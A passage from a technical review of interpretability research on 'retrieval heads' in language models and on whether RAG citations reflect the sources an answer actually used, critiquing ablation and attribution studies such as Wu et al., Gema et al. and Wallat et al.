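| More induction activity makes a model better at few-shot tasks | Evidence against: added snippets raised activity but not performance (*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*) | Three model sizes, up to 1 billion parameters |

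## Judging claims about retrieval from a long context

The claim that a few heads fetch facts from long documents comes from Wu and colleagues. They scanned models from the Llama 2, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families and classified 3 to 6% of the heads as retrieval heads. They then masked the top ones and concluded that retrieval heads explain why a model is faithful to a document or makes things up. Later work strongly supports the claim that models need such heads to answer from a text, but the rest of the conclusion goes well beyond the experiments.

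### What masking the heads showed

Wu and colleagues wrote new needle tests for the masking experiments, separate from those used in the scan. They masked progressively more of the highest-scoring heads and compared the results with masking the same number of random heads. Masking the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's needle score to below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads had a much smaller effect.

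Once the heads with scores above 0.4 were masked, models started to return only part of the needle, such as the sandwich without Dolores Park. With more heads masked, they invented fluent answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. Each head therefore seems to carry part of the needle, and the weaker heads can't fully replace the stronger ones.

The effect was smaller on a more realistic task. Wu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct about recent news articles that it couldn't have seen in training. Masking retrieval heads lowered its F1 score by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two reported results, while masking random heads made no significant difference. The model kept most of its ability to answer from the articles, so other heads can apparently provide much of that ability.

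Wu and colleagues also tested the model on exam questions (MMLU), questions that combine several facts (MuSiQue) and school maths problems (GSM8K). When the model had to answer at once, masking either kind of head had little effect. When it wrote out its reasoning first, masking retrieval heads greatly reduced its performance, and it overlooked information in the question. They suggest that the immediate answers came from memory. This is plausible for exam questions, but a maths problem contains its own numbers, which the model can't know beforehand. Without written reasoning, the model may have scored so low on these problems that masking could hardly lower its score.

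### Why this does not explain factuality

Masking tests whether a model needs certain heads to repeat the needle. The paper's title claims that these heads explain factuality, which Wu and colleagues support with a correlation. Retrieval heads were always active when the model found the needle, and inactive or only partly active when it made something up.

Part of this correlation holds by definition, because a head gets credit only when the model writes a needle token. If the model writes "Golden Gate Bridge" instead of words from the needle, no head can get credit at that point, wherever it attends.

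Wu and colleagues also found that when the model invented an answer, the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the text, which doesn't follow from the definition of a retrieval head. Heads often do this when nothing matches their query, so the failure may have begun in an earlier component that supplies the query. Restoring the heads' normal outputs in a failed run would test whether their inactivity caused the error, but Wu and colleagues only removed heads.

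Wu and colleagues' own error analysis contains the clearest evidence against the title. In some runs with no heads masked, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong section, and the model extracted irrelevant content. Suppose a lease sets a notice period of 30 days for the tenant and 90 for the landlord, and a model says that the tenant must give 90. The heads may have copied the number accurately, but from the landlord's clause. Retrieval heads can therefore be active whether the answer is right or wrong, and Wu and colleagues don't report how often such errors occurred.

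"Factuality" is also a misleading word for what a needle test measures, which is whether the answer matches the text. A model that recommends the Golden Gate Bridge when the text recommends something else fails the test without saying anything false about San Francisco. If a document contains a mistake, a model with working retrieval heads will probably repeat it.

### Retrieval without literal copying

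Logit-Contribution Scoring ranks heads by how much their output contributes to the answer, so it can be used to test retrieval that isn't literal copying. Gema and colleagues used it to choose heads on NoLiMa, a set of needle tests that require understanding the needle, then removed those heads in separate trials and measured the effect. They tested six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

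The intervention is called mean ablation, but it replaces a head's query with an average query and doesn't directly replace the head's output. The question then no longer affects where the head attends. Its attention spreads over the text, and it still outputs a blend of information from there. A drop in performance therefore shows that the model needs these heads to attend selectively.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the model's answer shares with the expected one. The unmodified model scored 0.401.

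| Heads chosen by | ROUGE-L, 5 heads removed | ROUGE-L, 50 heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Retrieval score on ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |
| Random choice | between 0.358 and 0.402 for all numbers removed | |

Gema and colleagues also compared the needle with the rest of the text using attention weights alone, to find out how much of the improvement comes from measuring what a head writes. Removing 50 heads chosen this way left Qwen3-8B at 0.148, about halfway between the older method's 0.292 and zero. So about half of the improvement came from comparing the needle with the rest of the text, which doesn't involve the OV circuit.

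The advantage of measuring what heads write varied between models. In Qwen3-32B, removing the top 50 heads left 0.077 when the full score chose them and 0.346 when attention alone did. The two methods were about equal in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, attention alone did better, leaving 0.118 after 20 heads were removed, compared with 0.369 for the full score. The tuned-lens version of the score closed much of this gap when many heads were removed but chose worse heads at the top of the list. Gema and colleagues conclude that, in this model, where a head attends carries more causal information than any linear measure of what it writes.

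To check that the heads don't matter for everything, they tested the models on matching cities to countries, popular trivia, and sums such as 47 + 23. They then calculated

dissociation = relative loss on retrieval − average relative loss on these tasks

where 1 means that retrieval is gone and nothing else has changed. In all six models, Logit-Contribution Scoring reached a higher peak than the other methods, and accuracy on the control tasks stayed near normal. The sums are a better control than they may seem. The model has to move both numbers to the last position, which only attention heads can do, so the removed heads aren't needed for all reading from a prompt. But the control questions are short, and the needle texts run to thousands of tokens. Spreading a head's attention may do more harm in a long text whatever the task. A control task with an equally long text and nothing to look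 up would settle this.

### The circularity objection

Logit-Contribution Scoring picks heads that push towards the right answer, so removing them should lower that answer's logit almost by construction, whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues raise this objection and answer it by removing the 50 lowest-scoring heads in each model. These heads all have negative scores, which Gema and colleagues interpret as a sign that the heads push towards the answer mainly while reading other parts of the text. If circularity explained the main result, removing these heads should also do damage, but it had no more effect than removing random ones.

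This control is weaker than it looks, because a head also gets a negative score if it *lowers* the answer's logit while reading the needle, and removing such a head should help. The intervention may also hardly affect the heads that fit the description, since it stops a head from concentrating on the needle, but a head that reads mainly from the rest of the text can go on doing so. A fairer test would be to delete the outputs of heads with a matched total contribution to the answer's logit.

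Two other results are stronger evidence against the objection. The attention-only score doesn't use the answer's logit, yet the heads it selected still mattered a great deal. And if the heads merely promoted the right answer, removing them should also hurt performance when the model answers from memory, but it did little harm there.

Removing the heads also lowered accuracy on tasks that were not used to choose them. In Qwen3-8B, removing 50 of them lowered accuracy on MuSiQue from 0.55 to 0.08. On BABILong, which requires the model to work out where an object ended up in a long story, accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.20. Across six models and two tasks, removing random heads changed accuracy by more than 0.05 in only one of twelve cases.

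Neither list of heads is consistently better across these tasks. Removing the heads chosen by Logit-Contribution Scoring did the most damage in six of the twelve cases. On MuSiQue, removing the older method's heads did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1. On BABILong, removing the older method's heads slightly raised accuracy in three models. Gema and colleagues suggest that MuSiQue needs both literal and non-literal retrieval.

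The two kinds of retrieval share some heads. Disabling the heads chosen on NoLiMa also lowered scores on ordinary needle tests in five of six models, though less severely. Presumably some heads help whenever the model has to read the needle, and others help only when the answer requires interpretation.

All these results concern groups of heads. Gema and colleagues advise treating their list of heads as a set that matters collectively, because it overlaps so little with the list found by patching heads one at a time. In an experiment by Bayram, masking 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 reduced recall of a five-character passphrase from 100% to zero, while masking 87 other heads had no effect. But changing a single retrieval head made no visible difference, which Bayram attributes to the model's large margin for the right answer.

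### Heads that respond to the question

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* measures retrieval earlier, before the model has written anything. It scores each head by the amount of attention from the words of the question to the relevant passage. The method needs labels for the relevant passages but no answers, and 70 examples of questions about long chat histories were enough to choose the heads.

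Masking the top 32 heads by the new score almost eliminated Llama-3.1-8B's ability to find the needle in needle-in-a-haystack tests. Masking the top 32 by the original retrieval score had a much smaller effect, even though only the original score is derived from such tests. Only 8 heads were on both lists.

One possible explanation is that some heads locate the passage while the model reads the question, and others copy from it later. Removing the first group would then also disable the second, much as an induction head fails without the earlier head that marks its target. Patching between the two groups could test this by checking whether the copying heads still attend to the passage after the question-reading heads are removed.

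### Do the same heads work at every step?

Most scores average a head's activity over whole answers. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied Wu and colleagues' criterion to each token separately in five models with about 3 to 13 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were active at each step, and 238 of the 1,024 were active at least once.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the sets of active heads at consecutive steps had an overlap (shared heads divided by all heads in either set) of only 0.28, so the active heads change between steps. Their overlap with a fixed list of the 20 heads that are most active on average was 0.35, and it fell to 0.12 when Lin and colleagues extended the list to 100. The researchers conclude that even the longer list misses most of the active heads.

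Llama-3.1-8B seems to draw on different members of a fairly stable pool of heads, and occasionally on heads outside it. If 13 heads are active and the list has 100, the overlap can't exceed 13/100, or 0.13, even when every active head is on the list. An overlap of 0.12 therefore means that the list contains nearly all the active heads. By the same reasoning, the list of 20 contains about 8 or 9 of the 13.

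Lin and colleagues also ran each step twice, first to see which heads were active and then with those heads masked. This did far more damage than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list or at random. However, the comparison favours the step-by-step heads, because Lin and colleagues chose them after seeing which token the model was about to write, while the fixed list was the same for every token.

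As they masked more of the active heads, others took over. On average, between 4.5 and 7 of the replacements came from the fixed top 20. This compensation was limited, since accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20 heads. The result doesn't show that the step-by-step heads are a separate kind, because many of the masked heads were probably on the fixed list too.

The model's final hidden state also predicts which heads will be active at the next step, with a correlation of 0.93. On the ladder of claims, this is evidence of decodability, though Lin and colleagues describe it as planning. Once a model has started to repeat a needle, the next few words are largely settled, so a high correlation is unsurprising.

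*PeekKV* (2026), a paper on compressing the keys and values that a model stores, reports that the most important heads change between processing the prompt and producing the answer. It also finds that the most important heads are outside the retrieval group on tasks that depend less on recall.

The set of retrieval heads is more stable over the course of training. Wu and colleagues said that a model keeps the same retrieval heads when it trains further on long texts. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) found that every retrieval head present after initial training remained after further training, but that new ones also appeared. The average number rose from 4 to 7 in models with a head dimension of 128, and from 5 to 6.3 in models with a head dimension of 512.

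### Retrieval during written reasoning

Wu and colleagues found that retrieval heads matter when a model writes out its reasoning (chain-of-thought), but did not work out the details. Shan, Hu and colleagues studied these heads with a counting task in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026). They scattered up to ten records about cities through texts of about 10,000 tokens and asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B how many records there were. The models either answered at once or listed the records first. The researchers chose heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another.

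When the models answered at once, the selected heads spread their attention over many records. Removing them changed the count by 54.5% of the true number in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads from the same layers. When the models made a list, the selected heads attended mainly to the next record. Removing these heads had the following effects:

| Increase in failures, in percentage points | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
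|---|---|---|
| Next record, selected heads | 60 | 80 |
| Next record, layer-matched random heads | 10 | 6.7 |
| Final count, selected heads | 100 | 100 |
| Final count, layer-matched random heads | 36.7 | 56.7 |

The results for the next record are better evidence than those for the final count, because removing random heads often ruined the final count too. This suggests that completing a long list is easily disrupted. In Qwen, the researchers also removed 128 of 1,152 heads, which is a large number for a specialised group.

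To test what the final count depends on, they then held the finished list fixed and zeroed the model's internal vectors for the original records. Accuracy stayed at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma. Zeroing the vectors for the list instead reduced accuracy to 1% in Qwen and 15% in Gemma. By the time these models answer, they are therefore reading from the list they wrote, and the document affects the answer only through that list. If the model skips or miscopies a record when writing the list, heads that read the list perfectly will still carry the mistake into the count.

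Shan and colleagues also have some evidence about how the model selects the next record. They took the internal state at one item of the list and inserted it at the item before. Qwen then skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when they reinserted the item's own state. So information in the notes directs where the model reads next. Shan and colleagues point out that the inserted state contains the record as well as any running count, so they can't determine from this experiment which of them matters.

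### Heads for pictures and speech

Models that accept images have a similar problem when a question concerns only one of many images. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ranks heads in two ways in four such models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Pointer heads* attend most to the right image. *Writer heads* produce an output from which a small trained classifier can identify that image.

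The best single pointer head picked the right image out of ten in 79 to 84% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 57% for CLIP, a widely used system for matching pictures with text. But only 35 to 47 of the top 100 pointer heads were also among the top 100 writer heads.

Park and colleagues then zeroed the outputs of up to 30 heads that were on both lists, only on the pointer list, or only on the writer list. They chose this over Gema and colleagues' method because a head with a masked query still produces output. They zeroed the outputs while the model read the key part of the question, not while it answered.

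Removing heads on both the pointer and writer lists lowered accuracy most consistently. Removing pointer-only heads had a modest effect, and removing writer-only heads had little more effect than removing random ones. The model may therefore not need the information that a probe can read from writer-only heads. Heads on both lists may also rank higher on each list than the other heads do, so their greater effect could come from being stronger pointers rather than from combining the two properties. Comparing them with pointer-only heads that have equal pointer scores would distinguish these explanations.

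Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* whether models use the same heads for sound and pictures. They inserted a six-digit number into a long video, either as speech or as a one-second banner, and asked the models to report it. In eight models that process both sound and pictures, 69 to 83% of the top 5% of heads were the same for speech and banner. The overlap was lower when they compared spoken digits with a task that required finding a natural image. Which heads a model uses therefore seems to depend more on what it has to find than on whether the target is spoken or shown.

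The ablations used separate examples, and the control heads came from the same layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, removing the top 5% of heads reduced accuracy on questions about spoken numbers from 98.3% to zero, while removing the control heads left it at 96.9%. This is among the cleanest demonstrations that a model depends on its retrieval heads.

Results from a smaller set of heads cast doubt on how specialised such heads are. Wang, Li and colleagues removed the 14 heads in this model that ranked in the top 20 for both sound and pictures, then tested it on eight other benchmarks. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, by 22.3 percentage points on maths problems with figures and by 16.3 points on questions about spatial relations. The additional loss was statistically significant on four of the eight benchmarks.

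They interpret this as a general role in using evidence. But all eight benchmarks require looking at a picture or document, so the result could also mean that these heads are important for most things the model does. Questions the model can answer from memory, like those Gema and colleagues used, would help decide between these explanations.

### One name for several mechanisms

"Retrieval head" is a reasonable name for the role of heads that read the relevant passage and that the model fails without. The experiments don't identify one mechanism behind this role. Depending on the score used, a retrieval head may copy the next word of a needle, spread its attention over ten records, or link a question to a passage. These heads read at different times and write different information.

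Evidence about one group of retrieval heads doesn't automatically apply to another, so claims about particular heads should name the score used to select them and the kind of retrieval. For example, there is strong support for the claim that a specific set of 50 heads in Qwen3-8B is jointly necessary for non-literal needle questions, but the claim that "retrieval heads fetch facts from the context" is unclear about which heads it covers.

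The ablations also cover only open models with roughly 3 to 34 billion parameters. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* also found heads in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 whose attention locates relevant passages, but it reports masking heads only in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Many of the texts are also short. NoLiMa texts had at most 5,000 tokens in these tests, Bayram's had about 4,000, and the longest videos came to about 24,000. It is an open question whether much larger models depend on equally small groups of heads, and whether models depend on the same groups in documents of several hundred pages.

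## Testing whether an answer rests on its source

Many systems that answer questions from documents attach a citation such as "[1]" to each statement. A reader of a cited answer wants to know whether the document supports it and whether the model got it from there. Experiments that remove groups of heads and average the loss over hundreds of prompts don't show either for an individual answer.

### Source support, source faithfulness and truth

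*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search step fetches documents and places them in the model's prompt. The paper defines a citation as correct if the cited document supports the statement, and as faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement.

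Because this definition of faithfulness includes support, it leaves out a model that relied on a document but misread it. Defining the two properties independently is clearer. Source support means that the document, read by itself, backs the statement. Source faithfulness means that the statement causally depended on the document. The table extends an example from Wallat and colleagues to show the four combinations for a model that gives "Berlin" as the capital of Germany and cites one document.

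| | The answer depended on the document | The answer did not depend on the document |
|---|---|---|
| The document supports the answer | Document: "The capital of Germany is Berlin." The model read the answer there. | Same document, but the model answered from memory and then attached the citation. |
| The document does not support the answer | Document: "Berlin is the largest city in Germany." The model wrongly took this to mean that Berlin is the capital. | Document: "Berlin has the best night-life." The model answered from memory and cited the document because it contains the word "Berlin". |

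The output is identical in all four cells. Comparing the answer with the document shows which row a case is in, but not which column.

Neither property guarantees that an answer is true. If an out-of-date atlas gives the capital as Bonn, a model that copies "Bonn" and cites the atlas gives an answer that is supported and faithful but false. A model that answers "Berlin" without using the atlas, but cites it anyway, gives a true answer that is neither supported nor faithful.

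Faithfulness to a source matters even when the source supports the answer, because documents change. A model that gives a tax threshold from memory may be right this year and cite the right page. If the threshold changes next year, the same model may repeat the old figure even with the updated page in its prompt.

### Citations added after the fact

Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents that match it. Wallat and colleagues point out that such citations are unfaithful by design, since they can't reflect how the model produced the answer. They experimented on models that write answers and citations together. They suspected that these models also sometimes answer from memory and then look for a document that seems to fit. They call this post-rationalization.

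They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model answered real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages in the prompt. They took a cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document and ran the model again. The phrases were usually two to four tokens long. A bare phrase supports nothing, so the model should have had no reason to cite that document for it.

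The model repeated the original phrase in 63 to 70% of the new runs. How often it cited the altered document depended on which document that was:

| Document with the appended phrase | Cited |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but had not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for other information | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues found that the model cited a planted document 57% of the time under one condition. In their abstract, they describe up to 57% of citations as unfaithful, which is too strong because the figure is not the share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

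The experiment also can't show that the answers came from memory. The passage that originally supported the answer was still in the prompt, so the model may have read the answer there and then cited a second document too freely. In the 57% condition, the phrase was attached to a passage on the right topic, where it could pass for part of the text. The results do show that matching words can lead the model to cite a document. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the extra text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and that checking this would require examining the model's internal states.

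### Why a necessary retrieval head is not enough

Even if removing a retrieval head changes the model's answer, the head may have read the wrong passage, as in the example of the landlord's clause in a lease. It may also copy a name from a passage that doesn't contain the relation the question asks about. For example, a head can accurately copy "Berlin" from "Berlin has the best night-life", although nothing in the sentence indicates that Berlin is a capital.

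A model can also omit a qualification. Suppose a trial report contains the sentence "The drug lowered blood pressure in patients under 60" and the model writes that the drug lowers blood pressure. The heads that copied the finding were active, necessary and accurate, but the answer is broader than the finding because it leaves out the age limit.

Finally, a head that seems to retrieve information from documents may also be needed for answers from memory. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) identified the heads that contribute most when three models answer from a document. Removing these heads also made the models noticeably worse at answering with no document in the prompt, probably because some of the heads process the question.

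### When the document and the model's memory agree

The hardest case is a document that contains something the model already knows, like the report in the earlier example that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Let the margin be the logit of "Paris" minus that of its strongest competitor, and suppose, with invented numbers, that

margin = −3 + 5D + 6M

where D is 1 if the report is in the prompt and M is 1 if the model's memory of the fact is intact.

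| Margin for "Paris" | Memory intact | Memory disabled |
|---|---|---|
| With the report | 8 | 2 |
| Without the report | 3 | −3 |

The model answers "Paris" whenever the margin is positive, which happens in three of the four cases. Removing the report alone doesn't change the answer, and neither does disabling the memory alone. This is the OR arrangement described earlier, with the report and the memory as its two signals. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

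The margin is more informative than the answer. It falls from 8 to 3 without the report, so the report contributed. If there were only two candidates, the probability of "Paris" would fall from 99.97% to 95%, a change that would be easy to overlook.

Even the margin can mislead, because heads that recall the fact might compensate for the report's removal by contributing more, as the backup name movers did when the name movers were removed. The margin might then hardly change. One remedy is to replace the report with a text of equal length while holding the recalling heads at their outputs from the original run. The fall in the margin then measures what the report contributed without this compensation.

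The answer "Paris" is source-faithful if "causally depended" means that the report contributed to the answer in this run, but not if it means that the answer would have been different without the report. Wallat and colleagues' definition requires a causal impact, which fits either reading.

They do state a condition for any faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its answer or reach the same answer another way, for instance from memory. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the citation was unfaithful. Testers should say which kind of dependence they tested. An editor who plans to update a document needs to know whether the answer will change with it, while an auditor may only want to know whether the document contributed to the answer.

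### What changing the document reveals

Removing a document, changing one of its details and inserting a conflicting fact test different things.

| Change to "The capital of Germany is Berlin" | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the document | Something about the document mattered, possibly only its topic or length | The model can answer without it, but may still have used it |
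| Keep the name but change the relation: "The largest city in Germany is Berlin" | The model used more than the name | The name was enough, or the answer came from memory or another passage |
| Insert a conflicting fact: "The capital of Germany is Hamburg" | If the new answer is "Hamburg", the model took it from the document | Memory or another passage outweighed the document |

The conflicting fact gives the clearest positive result, because it is hard to explain why a model would answer "Hamburg" unless it had used the sentence. But the test only shows what the model does when its sources disagree, and the model may behave differently when they agree.

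Models also differ greatly in how often they follow the document. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave Pythia-1.4B false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Across 62,992 combinations of country and city, the model gave the city from the prompt in 26% of cases and the one it had learned in training in 43%.

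In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) got a very different result with GPT-2 small. Their prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model preferred the false answer in 96% of 10,000 cases, although it completed all these sentences correctly without the redefinition. The wording probably accounts for part of the difference. "Redefine" cues the model to use the new fact, and an induction head can continue the second sentence because it repeats the first word for word.

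The inserted value also affects the result. Yu and colleagues found that Pythia-1.4B was less likely to follow the prompt when the country or the inserted city was common in its training data, so it was more likely to repeat an obscure capital such as Palikir than Beijing. Larger models in the same family, up to 2.8 billion parameters, more often gave the answer learned in training. A model that ignores one altered document might have followed another, so a tester should try several values.

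### Heads that favour the document or memory

If some heads promoted the answer in the prompt and others the remembered one, their activity might show which source the model used. Yu and colleagues searched Pythia-1.4B for such heads by calculating how much each head's output raised the logit of the city in the prompt relative to the remembered city, or the reverse. They then multiplied the output of the head that most favoured the remembered city, head 15.7, by −0.7. Answers from the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and remembered answers fell from 43% to 4%.

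This is a large effect for one head, but a multiplier of −0.7 does more than remove the head, which a multiplier of 0 would do. It reverses the head's output, so the head lowers the logit of "Warsaw" instead of raising it. The result shows that this head can steer the answer, but not how much the model normally depends on it. Amplifying the same head to steer the other way was much less effective, raising remembered answers only to 50%.

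The head also seems to specialise in geography. Its weights mainly promote place-related words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same multiplier to facts from several domains, both kinds of answer became less common and invalid answers increased. The activity of head 15.7 would therefore be a poor way to tell where an answer about, say, a company came from.

Ortu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the heads with strong effects all attend to the false answer in the prompt ("Google"), whether they favour it or the true answer ("Apple"). Those that favour the true answer do so mainly by lowering the logit of "Google" rather than by raising that of "Apple". This resembles the copy suppression of head 10.7. Attention to a passage is therefore weak evidence that the answer came from it.

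*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) reports similar groups of heads in later layers, which it calls "memory heads" and "context heads", and describes a pruning method that can push a model towards either source. It cautions that these heads may have other functions too.

Attention heads may be less specialised in newer models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results of Ortu and colleagues in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found that heads were much less specialised in Llama-3.1-8B.

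Kahardipraja and colleagues nevertheless separated two groups of heads in the instruction-tuned version of that model, as well as in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used a method that traces an answer's logit backwards through the layers and divides it among the components. For each head they calculated

D = average contribution when the model follows a document with a false answer − average contribution when it answers correctly without a document

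The 100 heads with the highest values are the in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the parametric heads. The two findings are compatible because groups of 100 heads can differ on average even if few heads have a single role.

In Llama, removing 20 heads of the relevant type lowered recall (how much of the expected answer appears in the model's response) by 14 to 64%, depending on the dataset and the type of head. Removing random heads had almost no effect. The heads also mattered on a second dataset that was not used to choose them. When the document contradicted the true answer, removing the parametric heads slightly increased how often the model gave the document's answer, as one would expect if the model's memory had been competing with the document.

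The in-context heads have at least two functions. Some process the question. Kahardipraja and colleagues took these heads' outputs from a prompt with a question and inserted them while the models processed a biography of someone else, with no question in the prompt. The models then answered the question from the first prompt using the new biography, with recall of 88 to 95%, compared with 8 to 18% for random heads. Other in-context heads copy text. When the researchers raised these heads' attention to a poem title hidden in a biography, the models wrote the title, with recall of 87 to 97%, compared with 4 to 16% for random heads.

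These are good demonstrations of what the heads can do, but they don't show which source a model used when both sources would have given the same answer. This is because D comes from cases in which the model had no document or followed a false one.

### How a model decides to cite

A model may produce a citation through a different process from the one that produces the answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation. Each question came with a short document that was either relevant or a distractor. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The distractors were random factual sentences with the same structure, the same type of relation and names of the same length in tokens. The prompt instructed the model to cite the document only if it had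 used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge.

After the answer, the model either opens a bracket for "[1]" or ends the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss measured the preference for citing as the difference between the logits of these two tokens, and patched activations between the relevant and distractor runs in both directions. They restricted this analysis to questions that used one sentence template and on which the two runs clearly preferred opposite tokens.

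No single head controls the decision. It involves many heads and MLP layers, which van Dort and Heuss call an "attributional ensemble", and they describe three stages:

1. The first MLP layer enriches the representation of "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries this information to "Uganda" in the question. The question has the same wording in both runs, yet patching the activation at this word can restore or break the citation.
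2. Heads and MLP layers between about layers 10 and 20 each add a moderate amount. Corrupting head 15.8 alone removes more than 60% of the citation behaviour, apparently measured by the normalised logit difference, not by the number of citations that disappear.
3. Late components, including head 24.13, raise the logit of the bracket relative to the full stop.

Restoring a single component typically recovered only 10 to 30% of the preference for citing. The components are easy to disrupt but cannot individually restore the behaviour, which suggests the AND arrangement described earlier.

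van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on a shallow cue, namely whether the document and the question mention the same entity. The experiment was well suited to finding this cue but poorly suited to finding others. If the distractor has the same kind of relation and differs only in its names, patching can't detect components that check the relation, because they behave the same way in both runs. A document such as "Uganda exports coffee" would separate the two possibilities. If the model cites it for the capital, matching the entity is enough.

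They also tried to correct wrong decisions by scaling the outputs of the components they had found. Multiplying the components that promote citing by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with very little effect on the answers. Multiplying necessary components by 0.6 suppressed 9 of 13 spurious citations and made the answers slightly less accurate. With only 13 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

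Across the full set of questions, scaling the ensemble up increased both correct and spurious citations, and scaling it down reduced both. The ensemble therefore affects how readily the model cites more than how well it distinguishes good citations from bad ones. A multiplier of 1.1 gave the best compromise. Van Dort and Heuss don't compare these results with scaling an equal number of other components.

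The final test used 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require information from several documents. A citation counted as correct only if the model cited all the required documents and no others. Scaling the same components by 1.2 raised the rate of correct citations from 0.1% to 2.4%, so about 98% of the answers still lacked fully correct citations. The citation criterion probably missed some valid citations, because the model sometimes wrote phrases such as "from Document 1" instead of a bracketed number.

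These results are good evidence that specific components affect the decision to cite in one model and one simple setting, but much weaker evidence about where the answer came from. Van Dort and Heuss expected a faithful citation to depend strongly on the model's representation of the answer at the position where it writes the answer, but that position was not among the most decisive. They suggest that the decision to cite may come from a process that runs alongside answering. But they did not map the components that produce the answer, so they can't tell how much the two processes overlap.

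In their experiments, scaling up the citation components on HotpotQA also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, so these components may help the model use the documents as well as cite them. Even if citing and answering relied on entirely separate components, that would not prove that the answers came from memory, because a model could read an answer from a document and then use name matching to determine whether to cite it.

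### Tracing an answer to passages

Other methods ignore the model's own citations and try to identify the passages that influenced the answer. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced one called MIRAGE. It first looks for the words in an answer that depend on the documents. At each word it compares the model's predictions with and without the documents, while keeping the answer so far the same:

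m = KL(predictions with documents ‖ predictions without documents)

Suppose there are only two possible words. Then m is 2.9 if the documents raise the probability of the chosen word from 0.05 to 0.99, but only 0.02 if they raise it from 0.95 to 0.99. The version of MIRAGE that needs no labelled data keeps words whose m is more than one standard deviation above the average for that answer.

For each of these words, y, MIRAGE then finds the word y′ that the model would have written without the documents. It measures how sensitive the difference in probability, p(y) − p(y′), is to a small change in each token of the documents. The tokens that affect this difference most determine which documents MIRAGE cites.

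MIRAGE is likely to filter out a remembered fact at the first step, because m is small. If it doesn't, y and y′ are the same word, so the difference is always zero and the formula as written gives every token in the documents a score of zero. MIRAGE therefore tests whether the documents changed what the model wrote, and reveals little about whether a document contributed to an answer the model already knew.

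ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, deletes parts of the text instead. As Qi and colleagues describe it, the method runs the model with different passages missing, at least 32 times, and fits a linear model to the probability of the answer:

answer score ≈ b + sum of w_s over the passages s that remain

The weight w_s estimates how much passage s matters to the answer. Deleting passages in combination helps when two of them contain the same fact, because deleting one at a time would give both a score of zero. If each is deleted in a random half of the runs, the answer fails only in runs missing both, and each passage gets half of the total effect. But deleting passages doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so all the weights will be close to zero for an answer it can reliably give without them. Qi and colleagues also object that the method needs many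 runs and gives one coarse result for the whole answer.

Kahardipraja and colleagues built a source tracker from the heads that copy text. They measured how strongly each head's output promotes the word the model is about to write, and trained a linear probe on these values to tell whether the word comes from the document or from memory. A weighted average of the same heads' attention then locates the word in the document. In one example, when the model answered a question about where "llama" comes from, the probe classified "South America" as coming from memory and "Meta" as coming from the document.

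The probe's training documents contradict the true answer, so the model's answer shows whether it came from the document or from memory. When the document and memory agree, the copying heads may still promote the right word, and the probe would then probably attribute it to the document. That would be reasonable evidence of copying, but it would not show that the model needed to copy to produce the answer.

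*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, presents a simpler method that uses the attention of one head. The method picks the head that most often attends to the sentence that best matches each part of an answer. It then cites the sentences that get the most attention from that head, or none if the head's attention is too spread out.

The researchers validated these methods in different ways. ROC AUC in the table is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen word from a document higher than a randomly chosen word from memory.

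| Method | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
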